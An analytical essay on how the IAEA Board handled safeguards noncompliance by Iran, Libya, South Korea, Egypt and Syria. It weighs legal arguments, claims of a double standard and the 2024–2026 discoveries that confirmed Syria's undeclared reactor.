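Iran set out its case in a letter of 4 November 2005, which the Agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 November 2005 received from the Permanent Mission* (2005). Together with later statements by Iranian officials, the argument runs as follows:

1. The Board can act under Article XII.C only if the inspectors have reported noncompliance, and they never used that word about Iran.
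2. Iran had already taken corrective action on the failures in question.
3. The Board went back to failures it had known about since 2003 because of a political dispute over a plant that Iran was entitled to run.
4. The finding and the report to the Security Council therefore had no legal basis.

Iran is right that neither ElBaradei nor the inspectors used the word "noncompliance". Its ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, was still making this point years later. In a dispatch from Iran's state news agency (IRNA, 2010), he described the Board's task under Article XII.C as passing on the safeguards department's reports of noncompliance.

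Goldschmidt replied that the report on Libya did not use the word "non-compliance" either, but this is not conclusive, because Libya had confessed and had little reason to contest the procedure. He was also defending his own staff's work, though he was well placed to know what they meant. Findlay offers better evidence, reporting that when ElBaradei asked the IAEA's lawyers in 2003 whether he had to use the term, they advised him that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. According to NTI's *Iran and the IAEA*, ElBaradei also told the Board in November 2003 that Iran had made a "deliberate counter effort" over many years to hide what it should have declared. The inspectors had reported everything the Board needed for a finding, so the missing word does not invalidate it.

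Iran's argument that it had corrected its breaches is also partly true. In the letter that the IAEA circulated, Iran pointed to more than 1,400 person-days of inspections and claimed that the finding contradicted the Board's acknowledgement of "good progress" in correcting the breaches. But the Board had acknowledged only progress, and in the same resolution it noted important questions that the Agency still could not settle. Even a complete correction would not have undone the breach. Article XII.C requires the Board to call for a remedy to noncompliance that it "finds to have occurred", which implies that a state can be in noncompliance before it remedies the breach. The Board had already applied the clause this way to Libya, which it declared in noncompliance and commended for its remedies in the same resolution.

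Iran also called its failures a matter of differing interpretations of the safeguards rules. That might explain why it declared a building late, but not why it told inspectors that gas had leaked from its cylinders when it had used the gas to test centrifuges. Zarif went further in a New York Times op-ed, claiming that in nearly all cases Iran had not been obliged to disclose its programmes. This is plausible for the construction of Natanz, but not for the nuclear material in the 2003 report.

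Correction does matter to what the Board should do about a breach. In November 2004, the Board cited South Korea's corrective actions when it declined to make a finding of noncompliance. Iran could reasonably ask for the same consideration, but unequal treatment would not make the finding against Iran illegal.

Iran had a stronger case about the timing. It had given the Agency design information on Esfahan four years before it had to, and inspectors were visiting the plant routinely and had no outstanding questions about it. Iran's claim that conversion had nothing to do with enrichment is weak, since it had told the Agency that the plant would supply gas for enrichment in Iran. Still, Iran was free to run the plant under inspection. The E3 turned to the Security Council because Iran had restarted Esfahan, and the Board then justified its finding with breaches from years before. Some American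 officials had never had much faith in the procedure. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, wrote in a memoir quoted by Findlay that going to the Security Council would at least "check the IAEA/UN box" before the United States did whatever else was necessary.

Goldschmidt replies that the Statute sets no deadline and that the Board waited because of promises Iran made in 2003. Both points are correct, so the delay alone does not make the finding illegal. But they do not show that the timing was free of politics. The Board used the threat of a finding to keep Iran to a voluntary suspension, and made the finding when the suspension ended.

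Whether this was politicization depends on what the Board would have done on the evidence alone. The facts it relied on in September 2005 were already in ElBaradei's November 2003 report, and they would have supported a finding of noncompliance then. If the Board had made that finding and reported it at once, as it did with North Korea, Iran would have faced the Security Council more than two years earlier. Political interests affected the timing, but until August 2005 the delay favoured Iran.

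## South Korea, Egypt and Libya, 2004 and 2005: similar breaches, milder treatment

While the Board was delaying a noncompliance finding on Iran, it dealt with three other states that had done undeclared nuclear work. In March 2004 it found Libya in noncompliance but sought no penalty. It made no such finding against South Korea later that year or against Egypt in 2005, although both had broken their safeguards agreements in some of the same ways as Iran. Critics who accuse the IAEA of a double standard mostly cite South Korea, an American ally whose scientists had enriched uranium to a higher level than Iran's had at the time.

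### Libya: a finding without a penalty

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. For years it had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors, buying uranium, enrichment equipment and weapon design documents from clandestine foreign suppliers. It then gave inspectors unrestricted access and asked the United States and the United Kingdom to help dismantle the equipment.

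The Board responded on 10 March 2004 with a resolution, which UN Secretary-General Annan passed to the Security Council in his *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General* (2004). In a single paragraph the Board found that Libya's past failures "constituted non-compliance" under Article XII.C, asked ElBaradei to report them "for information purposes only", and commended Libya for its remedies. The Security Council took note of this in April in its *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2004) and imposed no sanctions. Goldschmidt lists Libya's later gains: the United States stopped applying a sanctions law to it that same month, France began to discuss nuclear cooperation, and in 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council.

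The Board therefore had a way to record a serious breach without punishing a state that had confessed. Three days after the Libyan finding, it adopted a resolution deploring Iran's latest omissions but put off any threat of Security Council action until June (RFE/RL, 2004). Libya, which had confessed to a weapons programme, was found in noncompliance 18 months before Iran was.

### What South Korea had not reported

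South Korea's Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004. On 23 August, the government submitted its first declaration under the Protocol and told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. It said it had discovered this two months earlier. Inspectors visited the country three times that autumn. ElBaradei reported their findings to the Board on 11 November in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

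In laser enrichment of this kind, scientists turn uranium metal into vapour and tune lasers to a colour of light that only uranium-235 atoms absorb. These atoms lose an electron, so an electric field can pull them onto a collector. KAERI produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2 per cent and the highest 77 per cent, not far below weapons grade. The product contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, roughly a millionth of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

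The inspectors counted at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000, some of which only vaporised uranium or studied how it absorbs light. South Korea had also failed to report three older activities:

- In the 1980s it made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal, some of which KAERI later used in the laser work.
- In 1981 scientists irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a research reactor in Seoul, producing about 0.7 grams of plutonium. The next year they dissolved the fuel and tried to separate the plutonium. South Korea said the resulting solution probably contained less than 40 milligrams.
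- Between 1979 and 1981 it tested a chemical method of enrichment on 700 grams of uranium dioxide, with almost no effect.

South Korea had misled the Agency about some of this. In an inventory dated 31 May 1982, it listed the irradiated fuel as still inside the reactor, although scientists had already dissolved it. In 1983 it wrote the fuel off as a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated. Inspectors found traces of plutonium at the site in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not admit to the experiment until March 2004. It also refused requests to visit the laser laboratory in December 2002 and April 2003. When it let inspectors in a year later, it did not allow them to take samples and still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

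The government said it had not known about the experiments and that only KAERI's president had authorised the laser work. A diplomatic source in Vienna doubted this in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past*, citing the 14 government scientists involved, the expensive equipment and the earlier attempts to deceive the Agency. South Korea had also run a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, until the United States pressed it to stop. Ignorance would not have been a legal defence, because a state is responsible for the nuclear material its institutes hold.

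### What Egypt had not reported

The Agency found out about Egypt's undeclared work on its own. In 2004 it came across papers by current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority that described the work, and it raised them with Egypt that September. ElBaradei reported to the Board on 14 February 2005.

According to Goldschmidt, the first inventory Egypt gave the IAEA, in 1982, left out 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride (a compound one step short of the gas that centrifuges enrich), 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Egyptian scientists also irradiated small amounts of natural uranium in research reactors in 16 experiments between 1990 and 2003. They dissolved the uranium in three undeclared laboratories but extracted no plutonium, according to the Arms Control Association's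 *IAEA: Egypt's Reporting Failures 'Matter of Concern'*.

Egypt also left two facilities out of its declarations. One was a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium from used fuel. Egypt tested the plant with undeclared material in 1987 but never managed to finish it. The other was a plant for making radioisotopes, which Egypt decided to build in 1997 and should have reported then.

Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its safeguards obligations, an excuse that Iran also used. Goldschmidt thinks the excuse is weak after all the reporting on Iran and Libya. He also rejects the argument that publishing the research made up for not declaring it, because any state caught doing secret work could then point to an article and call the omission an oversight. But a state that wanted to hide a weapons programme would be unlikely to let its scientists publish papers about it, so the publications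 are evidence that Egypt was not trying to hide one.

### How ElBaradei described the breaches

ElBaradei had written that Iran and Libya breached their "obligation to comply", but he did not use those words about South Korea. He wrote that it had carried out experiments "which it failed to report to the Agency in accordance with its obligations", and he called this "a matter of serious concern". He called Egypt's repeated failures only "a matter of concern".

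These phrases mean much the same in law. ElBaradei's technical judgments of South Korea and Iran were also similar. In both reports he observed that the amounts of material were small and that the activities were among the most sensitive in the nuclear fuel cycle. The main difference is that he wrote that Iran had "concealed" its work, but described South Korea's refusals and false records without using that word. He may have thought, though he did not say so in the report, that the Iranian state had planned its deception and that a few scientists were behind the South Korean one.

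### The chairman's conclusion

The Board met on 25 November 2004 and settled South Korea's case the next day, although Reuters had reported that diplomats expected it to wait until March. It did so with a chairman's conclusion, a short summary that the chair issues and the Board agrees to without voting. In the seven-sentence text (IAEA 2004), the Board shared ElBaradei's "serious concern" that South Korea had not reported its activities as its safeguards agreement required. It also noted that the quantities involved "have not been significant" and that there was no sign the experiments had continued, welcomed South Korea's cooperation, and asked ElBaradei to report "as appropriate".

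The Board thus agreed that South Korea had failed to do what its agreement required, but did not call this noncompliance. A chairman's conclusion let it express disapproval without having to report the case to the Security Council.

Egypt's case came before the Board at a meeting that opened on 28 February 2005, and ended the same way as South Korea's. The Board did not even ask for ElBaradei's report on Egypt to be made public, though it had done so for South Korea. Goldschmidt thinks the Board probably followed the South Korean precedent and did not want to put Egypt in the same category as Iran.

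### Small quantities, confession and cooperation

South Korea's milder treatment is easier to justify by where its work was leading than by the quantities of material involved. Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz, which made its undeclared experiments much more worrying, while South Korea had stopped its laser experiments and taken the equipment apart. The quantities don't distinguish the cases well, since Iran's secret centrifuge tests used less than two kilograms of uranium gas and Egypt failed to declare far more uranium than that.

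South Korea deserves only partial credit for reporting its own breaches. It volunteered the laser enrichment, but only when the Additional Protocol was about to give inspectors more access. The inspectors had found the plutonium, and they also uncovered some uranium metal production that South Korea had left out of its August declaration. Egypt disclosed its activities only after the Agency asked about them.

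South Korea and Egypt both cooperated once the investigations were under way, and South Korea corrected its accounts. But Libya had confessed and cooperated too, and the Board still found it in noncompliance. The obvious difference is that Libya had been trying to build a bomb. If noncompliance means a grave breach, as Carlson holds, that difference would justify treating South Korea and Egypt more mildly. It does less to explain why the Board later found against Iran, since ElBaradei had reported "no evidence" of a link between Iran's undeclared work and a weapons programme.

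### The American alliance and South Korean lobbying

South Korea worked hard to keep its case out of the Security Council. Its vice foreign minister, Choi Young-jin, told the Board that "issues of a technical nature can and should be dealt with within the IAEA", according to China Daily's *South Korea appeals to IAEA over nuclear experiments* (2004), a Reuters dispatch. The American delegate, George Glass, said that the United States "welcomes and applauds" the country's corrective actions. Several non-aligned diplomats saw a double standard. "Allies of the U.S. can do what they want," one told Reuters. Yet Choi said that none of the 21 countries that spoke in the closed meeting asked for a report to the Security Council. If he was right, the diplomats who complained to reporters did not ask for one during the meeting.

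American policy was less protective of South Korea than the diplomat's remark suggests. John Bolton wanted the Board to report South Korea because this would make it easier to report Iran, according to Wolfsthal's *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council* (2004). The journalist Gareth Porter writes that the United States gave up the idea after Iran and the E3 reached their Paris agreement in mid-November, when a report on Iran was no longer likely. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, then told the South Koreans that Washington would accept their explanation. On this account, the United States had political motives for how it treated South Korea, but they were largely about Iran rather than loyalty to an ally.

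Wolfsthal, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, wanted the Board to report South Korea to the Security Council for a friendlier reason. He proposed that every member of the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme except North Korea sponsor a resolution praising South Korea's openness, closing the matter and calling on North Korea to follow the same path. The Libyan case suggests that this could have worked, but South Korea had more to lose than Libya. Western diplomats told Reuters that South Korea would "lose face", especially while North Korea was accused of much worse.

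Goldschmidt calls the decision on South Korea an "unfortunate precedent motivated at least in part by political considerations", and later in the article he says these considerations played a dominant role. He gives two examples. The Board had not yet found Iran in noncompliance for much more severe violations, and a report on South Korea would have been embarrassing while the country was taking part in the six-party talks. Neither has much to do with South Korea's alliance with the United States, and the first is partly an argument about fairness. The Board had spared Iran a finding for a year, so it would have looked inconsistent if it had made one against South Korea.

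Porter, citing a Washington Post story of 25 November 2004, writes that South Korean officials urged ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report and threatened to undermine his re-election. The threat would have carried some weight, since the United States opposed a third term for him for months, as Pomper describes in *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*. ElBaradei did report the enrichment, including the 77 per cent figure, but no public evidence shows whether any such pressure softened his wording.

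### Porter's charge and the case for the Board

Porter made the fullest case for a double standard in Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009). He argues that by August 2004 South Korea had admitted to all the same safeguards violations as Iran had committed up to 2003, and had also enriched uranium to a level that made sense only for weapons. South Korea had lied to the inspectors, he says, but the Agency dropped its case while investigating Iran indefinitely. Porter attributes this to American domination of the Board.

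Much of the factual basis for the charge that the Board's findings are political is accurate. As Linzer reported in *S. Korea Nuclear Project Detailed* (2004), diplomats familiar with both programmes said South Korea had enriched uranium to levels four times higher than Iran had. Albright thought someone in South Korea must have wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons.

Porter overstates other points. Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium gas, and South Korea had not. He writes that ElBaradei's report "gave no hint" of any need to find out who had authorised the enrichment, but ElBaradei wrote in it that the Agency would "investigate this matter further". In the week Porter describes, the Board had not found Iran in noncompliance either. On 29 November, three days after its conclusion on South Korea, it adopted another resolution on Iran without making that finding. The Board pressed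 one state harder than the other, but the formal outcomes did not differ until September 2005.

The best defence of the Board is that a finding is meant to get a breach remedied, and South Korea had little left to remedy. The Additional Protocol gave inspectors the access they needed, and they had sealed the dismantled equipment. Punishing a state for what it disclosed under the Protocol might also have discouraged others from signing one. Even Goldschmidt accepts that neither South Korea nor Egypt showed signs of military involvement or a systematic policy of concealment, though he thinks some of South Korea's early actions could be read as attempts to hide past failures. Later inspections supported the Board's confidence in South Korea, and the Secretariat concluded in its report for 2007 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

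The defence is weaker for Egypt, which had no Additional Protocol. Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, writes that Egypt searched the whole country after October 2006 and found more undeclared material, including depleted uranium. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors detected particles of highly enriched uranium at the Inshas nuclear centre. Egypt suggested that they had arrived on contaminated transport containers, but the Agency had not identified the source. The Secretariat left the first particles out of its report to the Board for 2007 and included them only in the next annual report, where it also declared the issues from 2005 settled. Similar particles in Iran had led to a long investigation. Goldschmidt sees no reason to think Egypt was deliberately evading safeguards, but he thinks the Secretariat was reluctant to report on Egypt.

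None of this explains why the Board could not have treated South Korea as it had treated Libya, by finding noncompliance, praising the cooperation and reporting the case for information only. In 2009 Goldschmidt proposed that the Board belatedly do this for both South Korea and Egypt. Iran can fairly complain that the Board was too lenient with others, but this does not show that the finding against Iran was wrong, because Iran's breaches were at least as serious as South Korea's. The Board could have removed the inconsistency by finding the other countries in noncompliance too.

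| | Iran | Libya | South Korea | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of undeclared work | Centrifuge tests with 1.9 kg of uranium gas; laser enrichment with 30 kg of uranium metal; small-scale plutonium separation | A weapons programme, with foreign enrichment equipment and weapon design documents | 200 mg of enriched uranium; 154 kg of uranium metal; about 0.7 g of plutonium produced | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride; 3 kg of uranium metal; 16 irradiation experiments from 1990 to 2003 |
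| Duration | 1981 to 2003 | Many years, until 2003 | 1979 to 2000, in separate experiments | 1982 to 2003 |
| Concealment | False explanations; dismantled and moved equipment | Secret until Libya's announcement | False records and denials; two refused visits | No deliberate policy shown; some of the work published |
| Cooperation | Wide access from October 2003, but with gaps in its disclosures | Full, after it confessed | Active from August 2004 | Active from late 2004, without an Additional Protocol |
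| Result | Finding in September 2005; report to the Security Council in February 2006; sanctions | Finding in March 2004; report "for information purposes only" | Chairman's conclusion in November 2004; no finding | Chairman's conclusion in 2005; no finding |

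## Syria, 2011: a finding about a reactor that had already been destroyed

In June 2011 the Board found that Syria had been secretly building a reactor at a site that Israel had bombed and Syria had then levelled. The Board relied on the Secretariat's assessment that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor, although inspectors had visited the site only once. South Korea, Egypt and Libya had eventually let inspectors into the places where they had done undeclared nuclear work, but in Syria inspectors could not properly test the assessment until the government changed.

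### The bombing and the single inspection

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The IAEA calls the site Dair Alzour, after the province, while many others call it Al Kibar. Israel did not publicly admit to the attack until 2018. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the report on which the Board later acted, Syria removed equipment from the ruin, covering parts of it during the work, and demolished and buried the rest within seven weeks of the attack.

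In April 2008 American intelligence officials told Congress and the press that the building had been a nuclear reactor, and released photographs of what they said was its core vessel. The Agency received the allegation in April, according to its February 2010 report, or in May, according to its August 2009 report. By then, at least seven months had passed since the bombing.

The alleged reactor used graphite and gas cooling, like the one at Yongbyon, and North Korea had supposedly helped to build it. Graphite slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction, so a state can run such a reactor without enriching uranium and then extract plutonium from the used fuel. According to the allegation, Syria had not yet loaded any fuel, and the reactor would not have produced electricity. The Agency also heard that three other locations in Syria were connected with the project.

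Syria replied that the building was a military one related to missiles, and that it had no nuclear dealings with North Korea. It let inspectors visit in June 2008, and they found particles of chemically processed natural uranium and traces of graphite and stainless steel. Syria then refused to let them return, see the three other locations or examine the debris. It argued that it owed the Agency nothing more because the sites were military and non-nuclear. The Agency answered that safeguards agreements contain no military exemption, and offered to protect secrets during a visit, as Blix had offered North Korea.

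Syria was more helpful about a small research reactor near Damascus, where inspectors had found uranium particles of a kind not listed in its inventory. Syria first attributed the particles to laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but the Agency's samples contradicted both explanations. Syria then admitted to unreported experiments with tens of grams of a uranium compound. In April 2011 it let inspectors visit the plant at Homs where the uranium came from, and the Agency accepted the new account. By May, only Dair Alzour and the three related locations were still in dispute.

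### How the Agency reached "very likely"

Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei as Director General, sent his assessment to the Board on 24 May 2011. The Agency had no reactor parts and no Syrian documents about the building, so it had to infer the building's purpose from several kinds of indirect evidence.

The Agency first compared the building's size and shape with those of known reactors. It measured the building on commercial satellite images, allowed for the large part below ground, and got dimensions close to those of the Yongbyon reactor. Two member states supplied images from shortly after the bombing, when the interior was exposed. The Agency identified a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, housings for heat exchangers and a pond for used fuel. It also bought a radar image, which agreed with the other images as far as its resolution allowed. It estimated, partly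 from the photographs of the vessel, that the core had 843 fuel channels.

This was the only evidence that pointed specifically to a reactor, and the most revealing images came from governments. Reactors of this type vary in layout, so more than one design would have counted as a match. The radar image gave the Agency only a coarse independent check.

The water supply was harder for Syria to explain. Before the bombing, pumps on the river could supply the building, and a second pipe carried water back to the river downstream. The system could have cooled a reactor with a thermal power of 25 megawatts, about the size of Yongbyon's. A missile building would not need such a system. Syria said the pumps served a civilian water treatment plant five kilometres away, but no pipe connected them to that plant until Syria laid one after the bombing, when it also removed sections of the return pipe.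 This showed that Syria's explanation was wrong, but it did not prove that the building was a reactor, because many industrial buildings need cooling water.

Syria had also argued that the area lacked the electricity for a reactor. Inspectors saw buried high-voltage equipment there and watched all the river pumps running. The Agency concluded only that the supply was "possibly sufficient".

The uranium particles connected the site with nuclear work of some kind. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles. But weapons makers normally use depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than the natural uranium in the samples. The Agency also thought the particles' form and distribution made a munition an unlikely source, though it could not say where they came from. The alleged reactor did not explain them either, since Syria had supposedly not yet brought fuel into it. The graphite traces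 were too small for the Agency to test whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor, and the types of steel had other uses.

Syria's purchases were the weakest evidence. Between 2002 and 2006, its atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. After the bombing, the buyers told the supplier to stop deliveries. The IAEA said only that it could not exclude a nuclear use.

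Each item had a possible innocent explanation, but Syria's missile story had to explain all of them together, and it failed to explain the water and explained the uranium poorly. Disproving that story did not establish that the building was a reactor, because Syria might have been hiding some other military work. To conclude that it was a reactor, the Agency relied heavily on the images of the interior. "Very likely" seems a fair description of a case that was this strong but rested partly on other governments' intelligence. It also exceeds the balance of probabilities, the standard that Carlson thinks applies, though the Agency never put a number on "very likely". Amano was more cautious about the three related locations, saying the Agency could not offer any assessment of them.

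### The resolution of 9 June 2011

On 9 June the Board adopted resolution GOV/2011/41, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), which found that "Syria's undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor", and its failure to supply design information, constituted noncompliance under Article XII.C. The words "very likely" appear only in the preamble. In the finding itself, the Board treated a probability as a fact, as a court does when it gives judgment in a civil case.

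The Board accused Syria of building a reactor without declaring it, whereas Iran had used undeclared nuclear material. Construction alone was enough for a finding of noncompliance because Syria had accepted the stricter reporting rule that Iran did not accept until 2003. Under the older rule, which Iran invoked for Natanz, Syria could have argued that it did not yet have to declare a reactor with no fuel in it.

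A finding based on a refused inspection would have been safer for the Board. In 1993 it had found against North Korea for refusing inspections, and North Korea did not deny refusing them. Blix had demanded a special inspection in North Korea, but Amano never demanded one in Syria. If he had, and Syria had refused, the Board could have relied on the refusal and would not have had to decide what the building was. The Board mentioned Syria's lack of cooperation in the preamble but left it out of the finding.

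Seventeen states voted for the resolution and six against: Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela. Naharnet, citing diplomats at the closed meeting, reported that 11 abstained, including India, Brazil and South Africa, and that Mongolia was absent. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, called this a margin of nearly three to one, which is correct for the votes cast, but fewer than half the Board's members supported the finding. If all the abstainers had voted against it, the resolution would have failed in a 17–17 tie, whereas the 2005 resolution on Iran would still have passed if its abstainers had done the same. According to Crail, in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, several states questioned the Agency's grounds for sending the case to the United Nations.

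The Board found Syria in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council in the same resolution, without the delay it had allowed Iran. The UN Secretary-General forwarded the papers to the Council a week later in his *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2011). The Council adopted no resolution or formal statement on the reactor and imposed no sanctions. Russia and China, which had opposed the finding in Vienna, could have vetoed a resolution. Two days after the Board's vote, Hibbs (2011) had warned in *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council* that flaws in the Board's text might also make it harder for the Council to act.

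### Late intelligence, a vanished building and an uprising

The Agency made one of the main complaints about the case. Amano wrote that it regretted not having received the intelligence "in a timely manner" and the use of force before it could establish the facts. The Board repeated this in its resolution. If Israel or the United States had shared the intelligence with the Agency before September 2007, inspectors could have asked to see the building while it stood. Instead, Israel destroyed the best evidence, and by May 2011 it had still given the Agency no additional information about the munitions that had been offered as an explanation for the uranium.

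That is a serious criticism of Israel. An accuser who destroys evidence should not normally benefit from its loss, and this would have been a good reason to doubt the finding if Syria had preserved what was left. But Syria controlled the debris after the bombing and chose to bury it. It could have supported its missile story by showing inspectors the salvaged equipment or the building plans. The attack also did not cancel Syria's duty to declare the reactor, which had begun years earlier.

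Critics could also say that a destroyed reactor threatened nobody. This does not matter under Article XII.C, because the Board has to decide whether a breach occurred. It had already reported Romania over an earlier regime's plutonium. The fuel was also a practical concern, since a nearly finished reactor needs tonnes of it and nobody had accounted for any. By January 2013, an article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) was discussing the reporting duties that would apply if Syria shipped uranium metal and fuel assemblies to Iran.

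The timing is harder to defend. Syrians had begun protesting against President Bashar al-Assad in March 2011, and by June the United States and the European Union had imposed sanctions over his crackdown. Most of the evidence about the building dated from 2007 and 2008, so no new discovery explains the timing. Syria had also promised Amano on 26 May that it would cooperate, and the Board voted two weeks later, although it had given Iran months to keep such promises.

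World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* quotes Amano's reply that Syria had had "ample time" to cooperate. Hibbs reports that the resolution's supporters thought the credibility of safeguards was at stake after nearly four years of Syrian defiance. Amano had already written to Syria's foreign minister in November 2010, four months before the protests, asking for prompt access. The minister replied in February that cooperation would continue, but Syria still did not discuss the building. The uprising probably made some governments less patient with Assad, but it does not explain why the Agency had a case against him. More time probably would not have helped, since Syria never fully answered the Agency's questions while he was in power.

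### What inspectors found between 2024 and 2026

In March 2024 Assad's government agreed to work with the Agency on its unresolved questions. Inspectors took samples at two of the three related locations that June and at the third in October. Rebels overthrew Assad in December. In June 2025 Director General Rafael Grossi gave the results to the new government, as he recounted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). Samples from one location contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Some of the particles were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel.

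Some news stories, including The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), place those samples at the reactor site, but the Agency's report clearly states that they came from elsewhere. In 2025, therefore, the Agency had evidence of undeclared uranium work at a site allegedly linked to the reactor but had learned nothing new about the building.

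Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised Grossi full transparency. On 17 July 2026 his government told the Agency about an undeclared site, and Grossi visited it in August. Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. Dünya's *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı* reports that 55 tonnes were in 8,808 fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Grossi's team also saw a store of graphite. At Dair Alzour, excavators uncovered cooling equipment that the Agency judged "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor".

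The number of rods comes to a little over ten for each of the 843 channels the Agency estimated in 2011. The Yongbyon reactor, which is about the same size, holds roughly 8,000 rods. Syria therefore had enough fuel for about one core of this type, with some left over. The rod count also lends credibility to the photographs the Agency used for its estimate, which came from a government hostile to Assad.

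On 1 September 2026 Grossi reported to member states that Syria's former authorities had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a plant for making its fuel and a storage site. The report is confidential, and journalists who saw or cited it describe its wording differently. Internazionale's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, says the Agency confirmed that the building was a reactor, while the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI, also citing Reuters, says the Agency repeated "very likely". The difference matters much less than it did in 2011, given the fuel in storage and the cooling equipment in the ground.

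Al-Sharaa's government could hardly have made 55 tonnes of clad uranium fuel to discredit Assad, though it had reasons to expose its predecessor, as Romania's government did in 1992, and it wants investment and better relations abroad. Pierre Razoux, a French analyst, suggested to AFP that Syria might also hold material that Iraq had got rid of in the early 2000s, according to Al-Monitor (2026). He still thought a link to Al Kibar was most likely, and the Agency later reported that the reactor's fuel had come from a plant in Syria.

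These discoveries support the Board's main finding in 2011, that Syria had been building a reactor it should have declared. They also weaken the argument that no danger remained after the bombing, since the fuel survived and stayed outside safeguards for almost two decades. They do not explain why each government voted as it did, or justify Israel's decision to bomb the site before telling the Agency about it.

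On whether Assad wanted a bomb, Grossi said that he could not judge intentions, but that this kind of reactor was very efficient at producing plutonium, according to ABC Color's *Según el OIEA, todo indica que Siria tuvo intenciones militares* (2026). One of the three related locations had also been used for "planned reprocessing activities". Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations they visited on 19 August, according to Al-Monitor.

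On 9 September 2026 the Board unanimously ended the provisions of its 2011 resolution and commended Syria for "resolving its non-compliance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear* (2026). Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had proposed the text. Russia and China, which had voted against the original finding, did not object, though closing a case is easier to agree on than opening one. Syria remedied its breach only after a change of government, 15 years after the Board told it to do so "urgently".

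The excavation was still going on when the Board closed the file. A few days later, Syria's foreign minister said experts had begun removing remains of the reactor from under reinforced concrete, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026). Grossi must tell the Board what they find, but he said he had no mandate to investigate North Korea's part in the project, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast (2026).

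## Iran, December 2015: the decision to close the weapons file

The Board closed Iran's weapons file on 15 December 2015. The file concerned what the IAEA calls possible military dimensions, meaning signs that Iran had studied how to build a nuclear bomb and mount it on a missile. Iran denied all of this, but Amano had just told the Board that the evidence contradicted several of Iran's denials. The Board had much less evidence than it did when it closed Syria's file in 2026, after inspectors had found the reactor's fuel and part of its cooling system.

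### What the Agency suspected

Amano set out the evidence in an annex to his IAEA report of 8 November 2011, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. According to member states, Iranian defence organisations had run the AMAD Plan under the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Most of the work took place in 2002 and 2003. Senior officials then abruptly halted the work because they were worried about events in neighbouring Iraq. Staff wrote up their results and cleaned or disposed of the equipment.

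The Agency thought Iran had been working on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of highly enriched uranium until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. The main technical allegations match the steps in building one:

1. **Detonators.** The explosives around the uranium must go off at almost the same instant. Iran had developed fast "exploding bridgewire" detonators, and said in 2008 that it could fire two or three of them within about a microsecond of each other.
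2. **Shaping the explosion.** The blast from a single detonator spreads outwards, so a bomb needs a "multipoint initiation" system to produce a wave that converges on the core. One member state said that Iran had tested such a system in 2003 on a hemispherical shell of explosive.
3. **Compression tests.** Designers replace the uranium with another dense metal, such as tungsten, and check that the explosion squeezes it evenly. Iran had allegedly installed a chamber for these tests at the Parchin military complex in 2000. It could contain the blast from 70 kilograms of explosive.
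4. **A neutron source.** A capsule at the centre releases a burst of neutrons to start the chain reaction. Iran may have experimented with such capsules, and may have continued after 2004.
5. **A warhead.** Engineers had supposedly used computers to study at least 14 successive designs for fitting a new spherical payload into the Shahab 3 missile. They also worked on a system to set it off in mid-air.

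The Agency acknowledged that several of these technologies have other uses. Its best argument was that the different lines of work matched one another. For example, the explosive system in the alleged 2003 test had dimensions consistent with the payload that the missile engineers were studying.

Iran could have done much of the work described in the documents without breaking its safeguards agreement, because that work used substitutes for nuclear material. But in 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to cooperate fully on these questions, which gave the Agency a stronger claim to answers than the safeguards agreement alone.

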